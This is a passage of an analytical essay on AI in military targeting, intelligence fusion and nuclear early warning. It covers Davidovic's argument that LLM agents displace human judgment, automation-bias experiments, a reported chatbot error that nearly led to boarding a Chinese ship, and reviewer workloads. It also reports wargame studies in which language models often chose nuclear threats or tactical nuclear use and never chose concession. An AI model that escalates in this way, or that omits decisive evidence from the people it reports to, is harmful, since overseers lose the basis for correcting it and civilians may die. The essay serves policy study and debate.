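She means "explanation" in the everyday sense, as what people would mention first if someone asked why a bomb hit this truck and not the one behind it. Usually they would mention the intelligence. If an AI agent chose the feeds, settled the conflicts between them and decided that the evidence was sufficient, the explanation is mostly what the agent did. The strike needed the commander's approval, but that approval explains very little about why this truck was chosen.

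Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justify using these agents for data fusion or battle management in lethal operations "under current and foreseeable conditions". She does not extend this to all military AI. For instance, she thinks people can still reduce some of the risks of software that recognises objects for attack drones.

She answers three objections. One is that people exercise their judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. She agrees that nobody has to decide every step, but thinks the connection between human judgment and the result can become too remote. If an agent keeps revising its plan as circumstances change, it may produce a result that neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's explain.

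Another objection is that a person could supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously, because real supervision would satisfy some who want human judgment. But agents sift so much material, and so unpredictably, that she finds it hard to imagine any supervisor other than another AI agent. The person at the top would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected, rather than whether there is a hostage in the truck.

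The remaining objection is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic replies with a story about a prosecutor. A police officer tells her that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but he leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. She charges an innocent man. The officer's omission explains why, even though the prosecutor wrote and filed the charge.

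### How far the analogy goes

The story shows convincingly that the final signature may explain very little about how a decision was made. Whether the story shows anything about software is less clear, since a human hid the alibi.

Commanders have always relied on what other people selected for them. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that "we didn't have the number of analysts" and often left a lot of information "on the floor". Some of that unread material may have contained evidence that would have cleared a suspected target. A commander might be better informed by an AI agent that reads everything and passes on a tenth of it than by a staff that can read only a tenth, even if the staff passes on all of what it reads.

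Davidovic could reply that the police officer's omission was at least a human judgment, which explains the wrongful charge and which investigators can ask him about. When an agent leaves out a report, the explanation may contain no human judgment. That is a fair distinction, but the objection to the agent then rests on the requirement that a human judgment explain the outcome, rather than on the prosecutor's story, and that requirement needs its own defence.

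The four purposes do not support the requirement equally well. If the aim is safety, an agent that misses fewer alibis than police officers do is an improvement. If the aim is responsibility, one can reply, as Filler does, that a commander can fairly be held responsible for relying on a system if she knows how often it fails in similar conditions. The strongest reason for the requirement is that the families of the night workers at the warehouse may be owed a reason that a person has weighed, however accurate the agent is.

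A defendant in court also has a lawyer, who will probably look for the video before the trial, but in war nobody looks for evidence on behalf of the people in the truck unless the army gives someone that job. Agents do have one advantage over the police officer, because engineers can keep a full record of an agent's search and rerun it with the missing report included to see whether the conclusion changes.

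### Why she does not call for a ban

Davidovic considers banning LLM agents from data fusion and intelligence analysis but rejects the idea as unrealistic, because armies and civilian industries already use them for similar work and she expects them to stay. She leaves open whether an ideal world would ban them. By contrast, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* called on states and technology companies in June 2026 to stop providing AI systems for the kill chain. Widespread use is a weak reason to dismiss a ban, since states prohibited poison gas after armies had used it on a huge scale, but it is a better reason to have other safeguards ready in case the ban fails.

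Where people cannot exercise real judgment, Davidovic wants governments to stop treating human approval as the main protection, because it is then "window dressing" and distracts from measures that might work. She wants engineers to test agents in realistic conditions, together with the people who will use them, and to attack the agents deliberately to find weaknesses. She also proposes that some of an agent's controls be fixed, so that no language model interprets them, and that other software check, while the agent works, how its answer would change if the circumstances were different.

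She also wants governments to limit how far a person's judgment may be from the outcome, and to set that limit according to why they want human judgment. This would be the hardest proposal to turn into a rule. A limit of two steps, for example, would be hard to apply because an agent can divide the same work into two steps or two thousand.

These limits are all conditional, although her argument seemed to lead to an exclusion. Someone who accepts the explanation test and thinks a ban is achievable could argue from the same premises that agents should be excluded from data fusion for as long as they displace human judgment.

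### What experiments show about reviewers

Davidovic's argument is about evidence that never reaches the reviewer, but reviewers may also mishandle the evidence they do receive. They may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

Horowitz and Kahn looked for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with members of the public.

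The participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They judged by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they had ten more, with parts of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. After answering, most received a recommendation from a supposed teammate. The experimenters described this teammate as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer.

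In the full sample of 9,000, people were more likely to change their answers when the source was extensively tested. Automation bias followed a curve resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. People with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to defer, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew more. Few people knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

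Of the 529 West Point cadets whom their course director invited, 236 took part in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
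| Estimated rate of the same error when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the young members of the public. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had been extensively tested as when it had not, while the other group hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made little difference in either group.

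Kahn and colleagues think military education may help, though they cannot show that it caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public's practice score was barely above chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in it, age and sex.

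The figures for distrust need more caution. Kahn and colleagues conclude that rejecting good advice was far more common than following bad advice, in both groups. They say the comparison covers only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets saw five easier pictures each, with AI advice on about 44 percent of them, which makes roughly 520 trials with advice of any kind. The comparison has 516, about twice as many as contradictory advice alone should have produced. The count therefore seems to include cadets who had the right answer, heard the AI agree, and kept their answer, which does not show distrust. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

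The experiment may also understate deference in real work, because participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Maven's users see a yellow box around the object before they make their own judgment. For its most serious decisions, an army could require analysts to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, though this would be somewhat slower.

More importantly for Davidovic's argument, Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software did not alert them to it. Older experiments have measured them. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe a flight-simulator study from the late 1990s in which people with an automated aid noticed 59 percent of the problems it failed to announce, while people without the aid noticed 97 percent. The experimenters had told participants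 that the aid could make mistakes and that their other instruments were completely accurate. In a small NASA study from 1992, three-quarters of crews with an automated checklist shut down the engine it suggested, although the instruments showed worse damage to the other one. A quarter of the crews with a paper checklist made the same mistake.

These participants could have found the problem by looking at another dial, but an officer who reads an agent's summary may have no other source to check. French and Lindsay recommend limiting AI to generating options for people to choose from. This has the same weakness, because an officer who is given a list of options may never think of one that isn't on it.

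More reliable software may make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers who have seen 200 correct identifications in a row have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Armies therefore cannot assume that a reviewer will catch the few errors that good software still makes.

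The same military incident has been used to illustrate both failings. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to French and Lindsay, the ship's Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter and none of the 18 people in the command crew disagreed. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output under stress. The accounts conflict, so the case is poor evidence for either failing until someone establishes what the screens showed. French and Lindsay also give a clearer example from 2003, when a Patriot missile system mistook two allied aircraft for Iraqi rockets and American soldiers let it fire, although they could have vetoed it.

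Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that current evaluations of AI models, including developers' own tests, reveal little about over-reliance or about how people work with AI under pressure in a military hierarchy.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. CNN first reported the incident on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

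According to four anonymous sources cited by CNN, officials called off an operation to board a ship after finding that an AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo for an analyst (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, AFP in The Straits Times, 2026). Military aircraft were already in the air (Keating, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026). One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Central Command did not immediately comment.

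Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports the same incident, but Ynet, AFP and Keating all relay CNN's account, so the incident has only one published source. CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. It is also not known exactly what the analyst asked the chatbot to do, or how anyone discovered the mistake.

Keating may be right to call the case a textbook example of automation bias, but those gaps leave other explanations open. The analyst may have accepted a confident answer without opening the shipping documents. Or she may have checked documents that the chatbot had mistranslated, or had five minutes to write her report. Only the first would be automation bias in the ordinary sense. AFP's report is also inconsistent about who misidentified the cargo. It names the chatbot in the text but the analyst in the summary line.

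Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, gave Keating a more cautious explanation. She said bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, but AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the sources.

If CNN's sources are right, human review initially missed a false report but caught it in time. The report reached people across the military, and the officers who planned the boarding apparently reasoned from it much as Davidovic's prosecutor reasoned from the police file. They could not have caught the error by thinking harder about the report, because somebody had to go back to the evidence about the cargo.

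### The school in Minab

Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that the strike on the girls' school in Minab killed at least 157 people, most of them students. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault.

Keating also considers outdated data the likely cause, but leaves open what part Maven played. The Decoder adds that the military missed a note identifying the target as a school. The public therefore has a reported finding of American fault and a second-hand account of the unreleased Pentagon review, which assigns AI some of the blame. There is no published finding that an AI system chose the school or mistook it for something else, and none that clears Maven.

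Investigators can establish AI's role in a strike only if someone recorded it. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, the Pentagon, asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been involved. Nobody can apply Davidovic's explanation test without such a record.

From what is known, Minab only partly fits her argument. She worries that an agent will keep the decisive evidence from the person who approves the strike. At Minab, the military apparently had access to that evidence, in a note that nobody acted on. Final approval failed there because people did not check, a problem that predates AI.

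According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had declined over two decades while the armed forces concentrated on counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. So the human approval that officials present as the safeguard may depend on specialists whom the armed forces stopped training long before Maven existed.

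Palantir has since upgraded the software, according to a September Bloomberg report cited by Keating. The changes are meant to make Maven review its underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. This is a sensible fix for stale data, since a program can consistently check the date of every image on a list. But it also moves part of the checking from people to the software. An officer who knows that Maven has already reviewed the intelligence has less reason to review it herself, and if Maven consults the same outdated files again, it will repeat its error.

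### How long a review takes

Two days before CNN's story about the ship, witnesses raised the same concern in general terms, telling members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In the title, "authenticate" means to confirm that a target is what the system reports.

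The hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), took place on September 16 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the armed forces or a military supplier, so the panel was better placed to raise the problem of speed than to say how much time American reviewers actually have.

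Arithmetic supports the witnesses. Reviewing 1,000 targets, roughly the number that US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran, takes about 17 hours of work at one minute each and 500 hours at thirty minutes each.

| Time for each target | Work for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed to finish in a day, working 12 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 14 |
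| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 167 |

A reviewer can check in one minute that the coordinates match the building on the screen, but the analyst in the warehouse example needed two hours to trace five reports to their origins. A targeting cell of 20 people, like the one in the Army's exercises, could give each target about 14 minutes if its members did nothing else all day. A serious review would therefore need some of the staff that Maven saves.

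The calculation leaves out work done before the war. Staff can review bases and missile factories months in advance, and they may have reviewed many of the first day's targets then. An early review can be long and careful, but its evidence goes out of date, which is probably part of what went wrong at Minab. Targets that appear during the fighting get no early review. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC 17 News that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staffs must work through decisions.

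It is also hard to find out how long reviewers take. The 20-second checks reported in the Lavender case are disputed, since Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. An army could settle such disputes about its own reviews by logging how long each reviewer had a file open and publishing the totals.

A short-staffed army could review a sample of the targets closely. If reviewers chose 50 of the 1,000 targets at random and spent two hours on each, they would learn in 100 hours roughly how often the system was wrong. That estimate could give a commander reason to stop the strikes, but if they went ahead, the review would not protect civilians at the 950 unchecked targets. Omissions are even harder to catch by sampling. At the warehouse, the agent passed over one crucial report among 3,000 items. Someone who read 100 of those items at random would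 have had about a one in thirty chance of finding it.

Adding reviewers does not solve this problem if they all rely on the agent's summary. They need to get evidence independently of the agent, for example by ordering a fresh image themselves or by having a colleague whose only job is to search the original reports for signs that the target is civilian. An officer with such evidence and enough time can exercise much of the judgment that Davidovic thinks agents displace. To provide both, the army must either employ many more analysts or strike fewer targets.

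Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes a moratorium until, among other things, the speed and scale of military systems stay within the cognitive capacities of the people who use them. This condition limits pace, and an army could exceed that limit with a large human staff and no AI.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This would address the problem of relying on a single summary better than another signature would. But an old file that analysts compiled by hand would also count as a non-AI source, so commanders could follow the rule and still bomb a school because nobody had looked at the building recently.

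## Warning of nuclear attack and assessments that could start a war

An officer who receives a warning of nuclear attack also needs a second source, but the radar that could confirm a satellite's report may not see the missiles until half of their flight is over. Nuclear weapons are the subject on which governments agree most widely about limiting AI. According to Keating, nearly everyone accepts that a person should make the decision to use them. There is less agreement about whether AI may help to work out if an attack has begun. The case for limiting that analysis has four premises:

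1. An error may lead to a nuclear launch, which nobody can undo.
2. There are too few real cases to train or test software on.
3. The people who could catch an error have only minutes.
4. An adversary has reason to deceive the system.

### Whether better software would help

A nuclear launch can't be reversed, however good the software and whether the error behind it was a person's or a machine's, so irreversibility alone is a reason to rely on whichever makes fewer errors. It also makes some errors worse than others. A government with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate if it wrongly dismisses a warning, but if it launches in response to a false one, it starts a nuclear war. That is a reason to demand very strong evidence before believing a warning.

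Real nuclear attacks to test warning systems on will remain scarce unless there is a nuclear war. Engineers can test sensors on missile trials and space launches, but they cannot test whether a system correctly judges that several launches are an attack. Even the rate of false alarms is hard to measure. To be 95 percent confident that its system gives fewer than one false alarm a century, a government would have to watch it for about 300 years without seeing one, assuming false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate. Simulations could shorten that time, but only if they include the kinds of fault that nobody foresaw. Human officers also lack a record long enough to show that they meet this standard.

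A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and software that compares sensor reports in seconds could leave people more of that time to think. However, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that faster operations may weaken human oversight. Kimball also wants governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation. A president who does not plan to launch before the warheads land has much less need to decide within minutes whether a warning is true.

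Improving the system would not end deception, because an adversary can study the new version too. NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022), from a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, notes that hackers could attack the systems that detect incoming missiles. Few governments would gain from faking a nuclear attack of their own, since they might be hit in return. They have more reason to hide a real attack, or to fake preparations for one as a bluff. People can be deceived too. In 1942, as Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) recount in *Integrators at War*, the Americans broadcast a false message that Midway was short of water. The Japanese repeated it using their codeword "AF", which confirmed to American codebreakers that AF meant Midway.

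Human analysts share these problems, so anyone who wants a person to make the judgment must also argue that people can catch errors the system cannot. The usual example of a person doing so is a Soviet false alarm.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system showed one American missile launch and then four more, and gave the alert its highest reliability rating.

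In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Radar operators saw no missiles, although missiles that far away could have been below their horizon. Keating writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but Petrov said that he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. The alarm was false, caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

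Some invented figures show why his reasoning was sound. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 100,000, the satellites were certain to detect one, and they gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm would then mean a real attack about one time in 100. If false alarms were also 25 times as likely as real attacks to show only five missiles, the chance that a five-missile alarm was real would be about one in 2,500. A program could do this calculation instantly, but somebody would have to supply the figures, and no record exists from which to estimate how often attacks happen or how they begin.

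The case is weaker evidence for human judgment than its fame suggests. Petrov admitted he had never been sure, and he thought colleagues with a purely military training might have reported an attack. Three weeks earlier, Soviet officers had misjudged a South Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace, and a fighter shot it down, killing 269 people. The historical record also has a selection bias, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, there might be nobody left to study his mistake.

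A modern program might have flagged that five missiles were too few and that no radar had confirmed them, so the case does not show that software should be kept out of early warning. It helped in 1983 that Petrov, a human, had separate grounds for doubt and could act on them. Data fusion could remove those grounds. If software had combined the satellite and radar reports into a single "probability of attack", he might not have seen that the alarm came from one source.

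Two considerations support a permanent rule against letting software decide whether a nuclear attack has begun. No one expects there to be enough real attacks to test the software on, and a person with separate evidence may catch an error that the tests missed. The rule would still let software process sensor data and search for evidence that an alarm may be false.

Petrov had no authority to launch weapons. His job was to judge whether a warning was true, which is intelligence analysis. A promise that a person will give the order to launch would therefore not have required a person to do his job.

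### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. They also discussed the need for care in developing military AI. But the commitment largely leaves out early warning and intelligence, so either country could keep it and still replace every officer in Petrov's position with software.

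*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised human control in some form. The Arms Control Association has collected the statements.

| State | What it has said | Does it cover informing the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (May 2026) | A human stays in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes |
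| Britain and France (August 2022, with the United States) | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| Russia (2026) | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not explicitly |
| China (November 2025) | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons systems | No |
| India (February 2026) | Decisions about nuclear weapons stay under human control | No |
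| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Yes, by endorsing a 2024 summit text |

"Informing" is the most important word for analysts because it plausibly includes early warning and intelligence. But these states promise only human involvement or control, and an officer who reads a machine's assessment and forwards it to the president might be enough to meet that promise. There are no agreed definitions, and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds national positions unclear. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret large streams of data.

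Congress has said less about analysis than the executive branch has. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Execution comes after the decision, so this principle does not cover the intelligence behind it. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the section also protects nuclear safeguards, the working of weapons and the checks that commands are genuine. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, states that the policy allows AI in early warning. A White House framework of October 2024 also has a nuclear clause, which applies to national security agencies.

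A year later, the Senate's version of the 2026 act included a requirement to speed up work on an AI platform that combines missile-defence data to give early warning. Congress dropped the requirement from the final act, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. By mid-October, the full House had passed its own bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

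In December 2025, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep AI in nuclear command systems under human control and ensure it does not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Kimball calls such promises necessary but insufficient, and wants AI for early warning to be physically disconnected from launch authority. That would prevent an automatic launch, but a false warning could still pass from officer to officer up to the president. Kimball also repeats retired general Jack Shanahan's judgment that language models are "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in nuclear decisions, although Kimball's proposals would allow AI in early warning.

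Any international agreement would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to learn how a rival analyses radar data, they would have to examine its most secret computers. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, cites the difficulty of verification and recommends that states limit themselves and use AI to strengthen human oversight.

### Language models in simulated crises

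Several researchers have tested how language models handle simulated nuclear crises. Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the state and the wording, shuffled the options, and gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

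The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times to an escalation prompt in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

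The options did not include asking for more information, which is often what an analyst with a doubtful warning should do. The researchers reran a small sample with "None of the above" added, and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. They did not compare the models with humans, so the figures don't show whether officers would have been more restrained or more consistent.

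Payne's 21 games simulated longer crises, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing rival leaders. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Three moves became all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum.

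GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a time limit. On a scale that ends at 1,000 with all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 900 in those games and 175 in open-ended ones. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines. Still, tests without time pressure may be a poor guide to how a model would behave in the minutes after a warning.

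The games come closest to intelligence analysis when each model forecasts its opponent's next move. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, Gemini forecast a conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Payne's second example of Gemini misreading GPT-5.2 is less convincing because the forecast was close to the move GPT-5.2 chose. Gemini forecast a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule then turned into all-out war.

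Earlier studies had similar results. Jensen and colleagues cite 2024 wargames in which most models escalated, and a simulated conflict between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than human experts. Those models are now obsolete, and the models in both 2026 studies are no longer the newest.

These experiments do not directly measure how well a model would assess a warning. Drinkall distinguishes software that works out what is happening from software that proposes what to do, and the experiments mostly test proposals. How readily a model threatens nuclear war in a game might not indicate how accurately it would summarise a radar log.

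The two abilities could still be connected. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, the models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Part of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies, but a model that predicts North Korea will threaten nuclear war might also more readily classify an ambiguous launch there as an attack. Researchers could test this by giving models sensor reports that differ only in the country's name and asking how likely an attack is.

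### Deciding whether to go to war

Scholars call the decision to start or enter a war the "resort to force", to distinguish it from decisions about how to fight. Müller and colleagues, citing Erskine and Miller, say that AI's role in the resort to force has received comparatively little attention. They focus on software that predicts events and recommends responses, tasks that senior analysts usually do.

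Their main worry about testing is that nobody can know what would have happened if a government had decided differently. Suppose software concludes that the guns in the wood are there for an attack, and the government strikes first and destroys them. Nobody then learns whether they were there for an exercise. If the enemy retaliates, people may even take the war as proof that the software was right. Past decisions are also a poor guide, because each one typically involves a new enemy.

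Investigators can often check later whether a weapon existed, but not whether a general would have used it. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, searchers found no stockpiles of the banned weapons described in the October 2002 estimate. Testing can therefore justify trust in software that counts guns, but it cannot justify the same trust in software that predicts a first strike. A government that starts a war because of such a prediction cannot point to a record of similar predictions that came true, so it should have people who can explain and defend the prediction. A false assessment can also bring two countries close to war before either government has decided to fight, as the report about a Chinese ship nearly did.

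Müller and colleagues propose rigorous testing rather than a ban. They also want more attention to "integrators", the specialists who fit software into an organisation and make sure its users understand what it displays. In an early-warning centre, an integrator might do most good by keeping satellite and radar reports on separate screens, so that the officer on duty can see when only one of them shows missiles.

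## The case against permanent exclusions

Opponents of permanent exclusions usually want testing instead, as Müller and colleagues do for decisions about going to war. These opponents point out that a ban can lead to deaths too, because it leaves the task to people, who also kill civilians by mistake.

### Lives an exclusion could cost

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Between 2006 and 2008, commanders in Afghanistan tried to reduce this harm, but the number of incidents kept rising. They had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target. In about half the cases, however, forces had mistaken the civilians themselves for the enemy, an error that more precise bombs do not prevent.

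Some of the software that Lewis and Ilachinski propose might help prevent harm to civilians. Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before firing and miss somebody walking into the area, so a detector could monitor the wider scene. Another program could compare the image used for a casualty estimate with a newer one and flag changes, such as two cars that were not there before. Software could also warn that a drone is no longer following the original vehicle, or that a roof has a red crescent on it.

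Lewis and Ilachinski's test case is the American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, which killed ten civilians, including children. The crew thought the driver was a suicide bomber, but he worked for an aid organisation and had reportedly stopped at its premises that day. The US military checks whether a suspect visits places linked to the enemy. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, it has no equivalent process for finding signs that he is harmless, and software could help provide one. Better analysis might not have been enough, though. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the Air Force Inspector General's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake.

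Pfaff adds that states owe their own soldiers the best chance of success at the least risk. He therefore thinks a ban that puts them in more danger is itself a moral failure.

The best reply is that most of these programs help a person to look. An assistance-only rule would allow them, so a ban on delegation would give up few of the lives they might save. Their alerts also mostly give the crew a reason to hold fire, but a crew may take the absence of an alert as permission to shoot.

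A ban on delegation would lead to more deaths if software could identify civilians better than people can. The public evidence does not show that Maven can. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Those figures predate the war with Iran and cover objects in general. Maven may have overtaken the analysts since then, but nobody outside the programme can tell.

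Armies can also protect civilians without AI. In Afghanistan, new rules for air strikes and checkpoints helped cut civilian harm by 20 percent within a year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. They also found no armed force that chose equipment for its value in protecting civilians, so the argument that AI could save lives supports software armies could buy more strongly than software they have already bought.

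### What people got wrong about Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and probably held chemical weapons. "These assessments were all wrong," according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005.

The nuclear judgment depended heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story and treated it as support for their theory. The Army's specialists in conventional weapons reinforced the mistake by wrongly advising that the tubes were poor choices for rocket bodies.

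Nearly all the information on mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. In *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found more widely that reports often described the same human source in different ways, so analysts thought several people were confirming the story. Later assessments also built on earlier ones without carrying forward their uncertainties, a fault known as "layering" (Los Angeles Times, *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*).

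The analysts in this case shared an assumption, and so did several foreign intelligence services. This weakens the case for treating human analysis as the work of many independent minds, as its defenders sometimes do.

Their best reply is that some people did disagree. The Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, judged that the tubes were probably for rockets, although it accepted on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with it about the tubes but rejected the claim that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Kerr and colleagues also found that regional specialists had been largely right about what would happen in Iraq after Saddam Hussein, though policymakers largely ignored them.

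If every agency drafted its assessments with the same language model, fewer of these disagreements might remain. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), the computer scientist Morteza Dehghani warns that such models encourage linear reasoning and can discourage experienced analysts from using their intuition to find rare exceptions. Agencies could reduce this danger by using different models and having some analysts work without any, but models trained on mostly the same material may still share mistakes.

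It is hard to say whether AI would have done better in 2002. A program might have recognised that several descriptions came from one informant, if the agencies had given it their source files. But a model trained on their earlier assessments might have learned to assume that Iraq always hides its weapons. Researchers can't settle the question by giving the old reports to a current model, because it has probably learned that no weapons stockpiles were found.

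### Fifty errors of one kind

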